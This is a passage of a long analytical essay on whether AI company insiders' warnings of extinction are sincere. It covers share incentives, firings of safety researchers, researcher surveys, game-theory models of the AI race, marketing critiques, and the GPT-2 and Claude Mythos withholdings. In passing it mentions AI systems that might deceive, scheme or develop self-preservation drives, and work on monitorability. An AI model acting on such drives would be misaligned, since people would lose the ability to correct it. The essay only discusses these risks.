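Because the bosses approved, signing took little courage, and an employee could have signed out of fear, loyalty or a wish to be seen among famous colleagues. The signatories are also a small minority of these companies' employees, since Google alone employs well over 100,000 people. Still, the letter shows that concern about the speed of AI development extends far beyond a few disaffected researchers and includes people who run the research.

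### Shares and silence

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares that they can keep only if they stay for a set time. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff have to stay six months. He left two months too early and said he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, but they would lose value if governments took his warning seriously and restricted the company.

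Coxon did gain fame, with a Wikipedia article within a day, and he has said that he might take up independent commentary or work for an auditing body. A desire for attention is harder to rule out than a financial motive, though he could hardly have counted on getting that attention. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", his post got about 1 million views in two days, less than a hundredth of Coxon's audience.

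Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign when he quit that year, although Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million. He later founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

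Journalists reported the terms in May 2024. OpenAI then said it would not take back vested shares, and it released former employees from the clause. In June, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to drop such terms where they restrict criticism about risk, and to let staff take their concerns to boards, regulators and the public. A former OpenAI employee who said nothing before mid-2024 may have had no worries, or may have kept quiet to avoid losing a great deal of money.

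Employees still faced confidentiality rules and the risk of dismissal. OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the team studying how to control superhuman AI. He was also an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman, so outsiders could not easily separate a dispute about safety from one about power.

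### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

The same difficulty arose in 2026. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups in which they denied wrongdoing and wrote that messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

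Each of them described a different dispute. Korbak said managers told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on monitorability, which means building AI systems so that people can check what they are doing. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

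According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that the IT department didn't remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She said she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

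OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the researchers' work and agreed with their letter's requests, including having external safety auditors inside the company. OpenAI did not say which policies the researchers had broken or what information they had mishandled.

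Outsiders cannot check either account. The three researchers want to clear their names, and Wang confirms that she opened a message she should not have seen, which a strict employer might treat as serious. OpenAI has asked people to trust the results of an investigation it will not describe. In September, all three researchers had posted either in support of pacing AI or about safety concerns. But Altman had also publicly backed a slower pace, so those posts alone are a poor explanation for the firings.

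Whoever is right, other employees who cannot find out which conversation with METR crossed the line have a good reason to avoid talking to METR at all. The silence of OpenAI's remaining researchers therefore may not mean that they agree with the company.

### Who joins and who leaves

Even if every employee spoke freely, the staff of a frontier AI company would not be a representative sample of people who understand AI, because some join out of fear of it. Marks says he works at Anthropic in the hope of making extinction less likely, and a researcher who thought the danger imaginary would not have that reason to apply. This selection raises the level of fear inside a company, but it is not evidence of how great the danger is.

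Others leave because they are afraid. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, complained when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Departures like these make the remaining staff look calmer as a group, even if none of them has changed their mind.

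Suppose two companies each employ 100 people, of whom 30 are worried. If 15 of the worried move from the first company to the second, the worried share falls to 18% at the first and rises to 39% at the second. A survey of both would find a striking difference in opinion, although nobody had learned anything new.

Staff have also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Leike and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both joined Anthropic in 2024. Coxon may therefore be right that OpenAI's staff are unconcerned and Anthropic's are frightened, but much of that difference may come from who moved between the companies.

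Not all public resignations from AI companies are about extinction risk, and counting them as if they were would exaggerate the evidence. In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Brew, 2026). Sharma wrote of "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, because she feared how the company might use what people confided to the chatbot.

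### What outside researchers think

Researchers who never worked for a frontier AI company offer a partial check on what employees say, because company shares and hiring haven't shaped their views. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences in 2024. Alexander reports that most were academics with no company affiliation, and that over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

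He concludes that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. The survey is good evidence against the theory that companies invented the fear, since academics gain nothing from Anthropic's share price. But it does not quite show that the two groups are equally afraid. Amodei's and Hubinger's public estimates start at about the level that half of the outside researchers reached or exceeded, and Amodei's range extends to 25%.

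The numbers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%, but at 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI systems, according to Nolan. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should not have produced the higher figure. These researchers are apparently no better than other people at keeping small probabilities consistent.

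Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people with graduate-level or professional experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Two-thirds came from academic researchers, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5, for strong agreement. The average ratings for four of them were:

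| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The industry group was the most inclined to call the risks overstated, so working in AI for a company does not in itself make people afraid. But the group consisted of only about 18 engineers and researchers, who could work at any company, so it cannot represent the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. An anonymous poll of frontier-company employees, broken down by rank, would be a much better test of what Coxon and Marks said about their superiors.

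The safety group is smaller still, at about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. But their views differed widely from everyone else's, and they were much more likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI. Someone who expects today's methods to reach human-level research ability has more reason to worry about the next few years than someone who expects a long wait for a new idea. Amodei drew the same connection in 2017.

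Field found that respondents' answers fell into two groups. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The first group knew less about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Hinton's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek control.

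Field infers that researchers might worry more if they knew the arguments better. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents, for their part, were slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning. Hubinger and Marks are harder to dismiss for lack of practical knowledge, because they do technical research on the models they worry about.

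## Why do people who fear AI go on building it?

Samuel Marks works at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely, and the company gives much the same reason for existing. Anthropic makes a version of the race argument, the claim that a worried company should build advanced AI because less careful rivals will build it anyway. OpenAI's founders made this argument about Google, and Musk later used it to explain why he started xAI.

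The full argument for building AI while fearing it is that others will build it whatever one company decides, that a careful company with the best models can do safety research on them, and that a leading company can influence laws and rivals. The first claim shows at most that staying out is useless, so the case that joining does any good depends on the other two.

### OpenAI against Google

In 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Google already owned DeepMind. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, wrote that Musk was concerned that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

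Musk gave the same account under oath in 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026). According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he also testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google because it then had the field's money, computing power and talent to itself.

The founders were therefore afraid of who would control AI, and also that nobody would be able to control it. Starting a second lab is a sensible response to a monopoly, but it doesn't make either lab's AI safer.

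OpenAI's founders did plan some safeguards. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The company's charter went further, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first (quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A company that kept this promise would stop racing when the race was most dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and people who founded a lab because they distrusted the leading one may be reluctant to decide that a rival qualifies.

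### Musk and xAI

Musk launched xAI less than six months after signing the call for a pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. He said at the launch that he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* reports that he meant training the AI to be "maximally curious", which he said would lead it to favor humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. This is a weak safety plan, because an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them, as biologists sometimes harm the mice they study.

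Two years later, while demonstrating xAI's Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Such curiosity might lead someone to build AI even if he had no competitors.

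### Anthropic's case

Anthropic has the most developed version of the argument, and it relies more on research and influence than on beating competitors. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that a major reason the company exists is to do safety research on frontier models. It argues that smaller models are not enough because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only studying them can produce the convincing evidence the world will need.

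Anthropic also expects to influence its competitors. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He insists that the idea does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' practices when it leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

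Rivals still matter to Amodei, above all foreign governments. In his September essay, he argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. In a 2017 talk recorded by AI Impacts, he gave another reason to build it, which would apply even without competitors. He said "not building AI isn't an option", because he doubted that civilization would survive another century or two without it.

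Anyone who accepts all this has to explain when slowing down would make sense. Amodei now supports a slower pace, but he thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive or scheme, and studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory work, but he also says a slowdown today would give society time for public deliberation, and legislators needed that time at least as much in 2023.

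### A two-company example

An example with invented numbers can show which assumptions the race argument depends on. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to build advanced AI. If neither builds, each gets 50. If only one builds and all goes well, it gets 100 and the other gets 10. If both build and all goes well, each gets 50. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% whether one company builds or both do, and each company loses 1,000 if it happens.

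If both build, each has a 90% chance of gaining 50 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000, which averages out at 45 − 100 = −55. The same calculation gives one company's average result in every case:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | −55 | −10 |
| Company holds back | −91 | 50 |

A company does better by building if its rival builds (−55 against −91), and by holding back if its rival holds back (50 against −10). Both would be far better off if neither built, but neither can bring that about alone. A company unsure what its rival will do should build only if it thinks the rival is more than 62.5% likely to build.

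This assumes that a second competitor adds no danger. If joining makes both companies hurry and raises the risk from 10% to 15%, joining scores −107.5, which is worse than the −91 for staying out. Staying out becomes the better choice once the risk passes about 13.4%. If the newcomer's safety research instead lowers the risk to 8%, joining scores −34, which is better than before. The case for building therefore rests on the beliefs that rivals will not stop and that one more competitor adds little danger.

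The size of the catastrophe affects the decision only through the second belief, which concerns whether joining adds risk. If joining leaves the risk at 10%, the company is 36 points better off for joining whether a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 points or a million, because it faces the same risk either way. But if joining adds risk, the worse the catastrophe, the less added risk it takes to make joining a bad choice. With a loss of 10,000 points, joining stops being worthwhile once it adds about 0.4 percentage points of risk, compared with 3.4 in the original example. People who think human extinction is at stake should therefore be the hardest to convince that one more competitor is harmless.

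### A formal model of the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a more general model with a bleaker result. Two players, which he mainly thinks of as the United States and China, race to deploy AGI. The prize is worth V, deploying costs I, and the AI turns out to be aligned with probability π. If it does, the loser still gets a share S of the prize. If it does not, each player suffers a loss of D, whoever deployed it. The expected results are:

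- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player deploys first if leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is part of both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Each player therefore deploys whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's expected result is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). This threshold does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where each player rushes to deploy although it expects to lose by doing so.

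For example, suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 9, the AI has a 90% chance of being aligned and a catastrophe costs 1,000. The players will race for any prize worth more than 10, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 121. If the cost of catastrophe doubles, the second threshold rises to about 232 but the first stays at 10, so the players are just as likely to race even though racing is less rational.

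Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy also holds back, so the destruction a nuclear war would cause deters a first strike. In Tan's race, the player who waits has no such protection.

He then considers a player that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Both players may believe this, though at least one would be wrong. For a player with this belief, leading has an extra benefit, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of alignment. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who reason this way. With the figures above, a player that thinks its AI has a 90% chance of being aligned and its rival's has 88% gains a premium of 20, which is more than the cost of deployment. It would therefore deploy first even if the prize were worth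 nothing. Such a player races faster the more it fears catastrophe.

The algebra is correct, but much of the conclusion follows from Tan's assumptions. He compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. He thus assumes that rivals will not stop and that holding back gives no extra time for safety research. He defends these assumptions by saying that the race is already under way. Tan himself describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organization RAND that starts earlier, when both players can still choose whether to race. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first, as in the two-company example.

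His result also requires the winner to take nearly everything. As the loser's share approaches half, the threshold for deploying first rises without limit and the race ends. Today OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell AI at the same time, which looks nothing like a market where the loser gets nothing (S = 0). But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers called as an expert witness, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, according to SecurityWeek. If company leaders believe that, they will behave as Tan describes even if it is false.

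Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not stop the race unless it changes what the players stand to gain or lose. He suggests penalties only for players who deploy uncertified AI, and agreements to share the prize. The Hugging Face break-in partly fits his prediction. It persuaded Amodei to ask for a slower pace, but through coordination among companies with government help, which would change everyone's incentives.

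### Will rivals really not stop?

Some of the industry's fiercest critics, the researchers at MIRI, agree that one company or country cannot stop the race by dropping out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. It describes worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. But it rejects this as an excuse to build, and concludes that governments should stop everyone at once.

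Their estimate also shows how little a narrow lead can do for safety. A company six months ahead can spend at most six months on extra precautions before it loses its lead, and only if it stops improving its models in the meantime.

Rivals may also keep going because an agreement to stop could be illegal. Competitors who jointly limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, which protects customers from cartels. Felstead reports that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what safety cooperation the law allows. He thinks even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter companies from cooperating. Legislators can remove this obstacle.

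Karpf argues that the race is not inevitable, because technologies develop toward whatever makes money and regulation changes what makes money. On this view, "others will build it anyway" describes what happens under the present rules, and a company that repeats it may help keep those rules in place.

### Did each new company speed up the others?

The industry's history gives good reason to doubt that one more competitor adds little danger. OpenAI's founders meant to counter Google, and before they announced the lab, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers" to "try to kill it" (Transformer). Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic. When Musk started xAI, most of its 12 early staff had worked at Google or DeepMind, according to Fortune. Every founder could say that the race had already begun, and each new company added a rival that later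 founders could cite.

Anthropic's founders also helped start the race more directly, through work that let anyone with enough money see how to compete. In 2019, several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The same team led the work on OpenAI's GPT-3, which Anthropic describes as arguably the first modern large language model.

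Anthropic says it has tried to limit this effect and that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing it only when publicly available models were nearly as good. This restraint probably reduced Anthropic's early influence on the race, but it cannot explain the company's position in 2026, when Anthropic is at or near the front and every strong model it releases gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

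Amodei says Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record validates the strategy. Nobody can check this, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. His hiring story describes a plausible way to spread good practices, but he has the strongest motive to believe it. To justify the company's existence, those practices would have to reduce the risk by more than the added competition increases it, and nobody has reliably measured either effect.

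### An argument that suits whoever uses it

Altman used the race argument when OpenAI was a newcomer and Google was dominant. Karpf notes that Amodei makes his case while Anthropic is winning the race and has had two profitable quarters in a row. Amodei adds that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. A company in any market position can therefore justify continuing, and a Chinese company could use the same reasoning about American ones. The argument may still be true, but outsiders can't tell from a company's use of it whether the company is careful.

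The hope of gain may also distort the judgment of sincere people, and the gain isn't only money. In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would not have been treatable fifty years ago. That history gives him an honorable reason to want AI soon, which could bias his view of the risks as easily as owning shares could. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that its own work might be biasing its expectation of rapid progress. Quartz reads Amodei's January 2026 essay as saying that the prize is so attractive that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

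If bias has affected Amodei's reasoning, it has most likely affected his belief that companies can build advanced AI safely. Without that belief, neither safety research nor influence over rivals could justify going ahead. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

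Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think arguments about motives miss the point. In If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they answer that whether talk of danger raises money has no bearing on how a superhuman machine would behave. They say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that before Amodei joined OpenAI, they advised him against his push to scale AI up. In their view, a leader can be sincerely afraid and still be wrong to proceed.

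The same reasoning applies to criticism of the race argument. If motives cannot show that AI is safe, Amodei's commercial interest cannot show that he is wrong to build it. To refute the argument, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that no one can make a superintelligence safe with methods like today's. If they are right, a careful company that builds one first would still cause the disaster.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that doing so safely was impossible, but it may not find out in time. In 2023, Anthropic warned that, until very powerful systems exist, a world in which nobody can make AI safe might look like one in which safety is easy.

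## Does it pay a company to call its own product dangerous?

A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, but critics of the AI companies focus mostly on the profit. They accuse the companies of fear-based marketing, which means stressing a product's danger to advertise its power. Some call this "criti-hype", which *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines as the use of exaggerated self-criticism to promote a technology.

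Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues most carefully that warnings about AI help to sell it, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it to be. In his account, AI is so expensive that its makers have to persuade people it is the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could end history makes it sound that powerful.

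The Canadian technology writer Paris Marx says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI "generate press and impress potential investors". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling people that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

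A company can boast about its product's power without calling it dangerous, as Jensen Huang does at Nvidia, so calling it dangerous helps the company only if it adds something to the boast. The warning might attract more attention, or make the boast more believable, since people tend to trust an admission that seems to hurt the speaker. Amodei has said that AI companies that talk about benefits can sound like propagandists. A warning loses its extra credibility once listeners decide it is an advertisement, so fear-based marketing should work best on people who have never heard of the tactic. It should also work differently on customers, investors, recruits and journalists.

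### Customers

The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023 that "Doomsaying is great marketing", although he thought most signatories of that year's extinction statement were sincere. He suggested that if AI is powerful enough to end humanity, businesses, agencies and schools that don't adopt it will fear being left behind. Serazio makes a similar point jokingly, saying that software capable of wiping out civilization can surely handle work email.

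Calling a model dangerous advertises its power, but most buyers presumably care more about reliability. A model that can break into a computer network may still get an invoice wrong, and a business that buys it has to give it access to its own files. A worried company could still gain by presenting itself as the careful one, a pitch that suits Anthropic better than its rivals. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng describes this as playing the savior, whose product is safe while competitors' products are dangerous.

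Serazio's own research is some of the best evidence about what companies think customers want to hear. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes advertise AI for organizing a book club, writing a child's fan letter or handling a eulogy. In their advertising, AI companies apparently prefer to reassure the public. Warnings about AI might still win over business buyers who read them in the news, but if a company knew that fear sold subscriptions, it would probably use fear in its commercials too.

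Several AI chief executives privately worry that the warnings are driving people away. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports that they fear a "ban AI" movement by the 2028 election and cannot agree on a more cheerful message. It cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively, a smaller share than viewed ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, positively. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* says founders who told people that their product could replace them or do something worse now seem baffled when people believe it.

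The poll doesn't show that the warnings caused the dislike. Most of the remarks Axios quotes are about lost jobs and social disruption, and people have other reasons to resent AI, such as their power bills. Dislike doesn't necessarily reduce sales either, since people use plenty of products they disapprove of. In private, the executives have so far worried more about politics than revenue. Still, their unhappiness with the result suggests that they didn't plan to frighten the public for profit.

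### Investors

The charge that companies benefit from calling their own products dangerous is more plausible when the audience is investors. Axios says that making AI sound immensely powerful, even dangerous, is effective in fundraising because it supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. Ng writes that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to "gin up investor interest", reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot.

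Calling its own product dangerous is an odd way for a company to appeal to investors. If the product destroyed the world, they would die with everyone else, and a smaller disaster would bring lawsuits and bans. The warning helps only with investors who believe the product is as powerful as it implies but disregard the danger. Many investors may do that, especially if they think the warning is exaggerated but the technology is real.

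*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) proposes that hope and fear could both keep money coming in. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints. What he calls deep hype promises to transform civilization at some unspecified time, so investors never reach a date when they can say the promise has failed. He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it, including what AGI means, when it will arrive, how it will make money and whether humanity will survive it. In his account, the promise of abundance attracts funding and researchers, while the threat of extinction holds people's attention and lets company leaders appear as responsible guardians of the future.

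This theoretical paper is based on public statements and doesn't measure whether any investor acted on them. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, and so hardly considers that a warning might be a reasonable forecast. In the theory, early dates, late dates, hopes and fears all add to hype, so it is hard to think of anything a company leader could say that would count against it. The theory fits vague talk of doom better than the warnings of 2026, because Amodei's prediction about a botnet has a deadline, and outsiders can test whether a model can break into computers.

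In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) ask whether talk of extinction causes investment in AI. The two did rise together. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that the talk caused the funding, and they propose a simpler explanation. ChatGPT made investors enthusiastic, and their money helped to speed up development, which made more people afraid.

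Seven people, mostly academic philosophers, wrote the paper, but one of them, Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause. Their argument shows that critics have not proved their case, but it leaves open whether warnings have an effect, because they did not try to measure one.

The dates of some large investments offer a rough check on whether warnings attract money. Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, before the pause letter and the extinction statement. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest round for a private technology startup. The industry was in the middle of its hopeful phase at the time. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, within weeks of Amodei's grim January essay. A deal of that size probably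 takes longer to arrange, so the essay is unlikely to have caused it.

Investors put enormous sums into both a company that talked mostly about benefits and one that talked mostly about danger. A company evidently doesn't need to frighten anyone to raise money. Warnings don't scare investors off either, which supports the more modest claim in Jacobin that talk of extinction "hasn’t hurt business".

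Share prices provide little evidence because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded when Jacob Coxon resigned, and Alphabet and Microsoft have too many other businesses to isolate the effect on their prices. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they show investors or corporate buyers the same product description with and without a warning from the chief executive, and compare what they are willing to pay.

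### Recruits and the press

A warning can also attract staff. Samuel Marks joined Anthropic hoping to make extinction less likely, and a company that denied the danger could not have offered him that chance. In 2015, when OpenAI was a new nonprofit and DeepMind was expected to outbid it for researchers, a mission to protect humanity was one of its few advantages. Today's recruits can also expect shares worth millions, so it is hard to say how much the mission still matters.

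The same message also drives people away. Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo both believed it and left, and others may never have applied because of it. The evidence on either side is anecdotal, and nobody can interview the people who decided not to apply.

The gain in press coverage is easier to see. Jones, who writes for the British campaign Pull The Plug, says other companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage that AI executives get for their scary predictions. He blames journalists who repeat a figure such as 10% without asking for evidence. Ng calls fear an inexpensive way to get people talking about a company.

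Coxon's resignation post shows how much attention a warning can attract. But neither the post nor Evan Hubinger's reply agreeing with it was good publicity for Anthropic, so they probably weren't written as marketing.

Attention may still affect what sincere people say. Ng says he has seen people begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive praise or publicity, and become more alarmist over time. Once they have taken a public position, they also feel obliged to stay consistent with it. This could explain why Amodei's warnings have become much stronger since 2013, but so could AI becoming more dangerous. Ng, who favors open-source AI and opposes rules that might restrict it, admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and prefers to argue about policies.

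### Would it be a sensible plan?

Alexander thinks that if the corporate plots were real, "they would be incredibly dumb". A company cannot control what people do with its warning. Swoboda and colleagues point out that frightening politicians and the public would probably lead to more regulation now. They add that tobacco and energy executives, who were experienced at protecting profits, usually played down the dangers of their products.

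Most large technology companies have played down the danger of AI. Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg would have reason to talk about extinction too if it were good for business, but Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world while Huang dismissed the danger.

This is strong evidence against an industry-wide scheme, but weaker evidence against the charge that particular companies benefit. Nvidia already had a profitable product that every AI company needed. In 2015, OpenAI had no product, no revenue and a much larger rival, so it may have had more to gain from persuading people that humanity's fate was at stake. Altman's language became milder as OpenAI grew, which is at least consistent with the idea that fear is more useful to a newcomer than to a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

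Not all critics claim there was a plot. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that the extinction framing won over European leaders and helped the companies avoid regulation, but it considers a secret agreement among chief executives unlikely. In Serazio's version, the warnings could help the companies without anyone noticing. Alexander's reply answers critics who say the companies invented the fear, but not those who say the companies both believe it and profit from it.

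### GPT-2

Critics have the most reason to be suspicious when a company announces a model and says it is too dangerous to release. The announcement advertises the model's abilities, and outsiders cannot test them.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam, and newspapers described the AI as too dangerous for the public. OpenAI published larger and larger versions over the following months, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy.

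People who distrust such warnings still cite GPT-2 as a case of misplaced fear. The model wrote too clumsily to do much damage, though machine-written spam and fake articles became common years later, when better models existed. OpenAI had described its caution partly as practice for more powerful systems, so it can claim to have been early. But a warning that comes several years early still makes people less likely to listen to the next one.

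OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 brought the company far more attention than a research lab with no product usually gets, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in July 2019. Microsoft might well have invested even without the warning, since GPT-2 was an impressive model for its time.

At least one person at OpenAI really was afraid. Alexander describes Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, as "anxious to the point of paranoia" in those years and constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. Amodei's faction, which put safety first, usually lost to Greg Brockman's, which put business first. If withholding models had obviously helped sell them, the two factions would have had less reason to disagree.

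### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, Amodei's own company withheld a model. People first heard about the model when a misconfigured website exposed a draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft described Claude Mythos Preview as the first of a wave of models that could exploit security flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic had evidently written the draft for publication, so the leak does not show what its staff thought in private.

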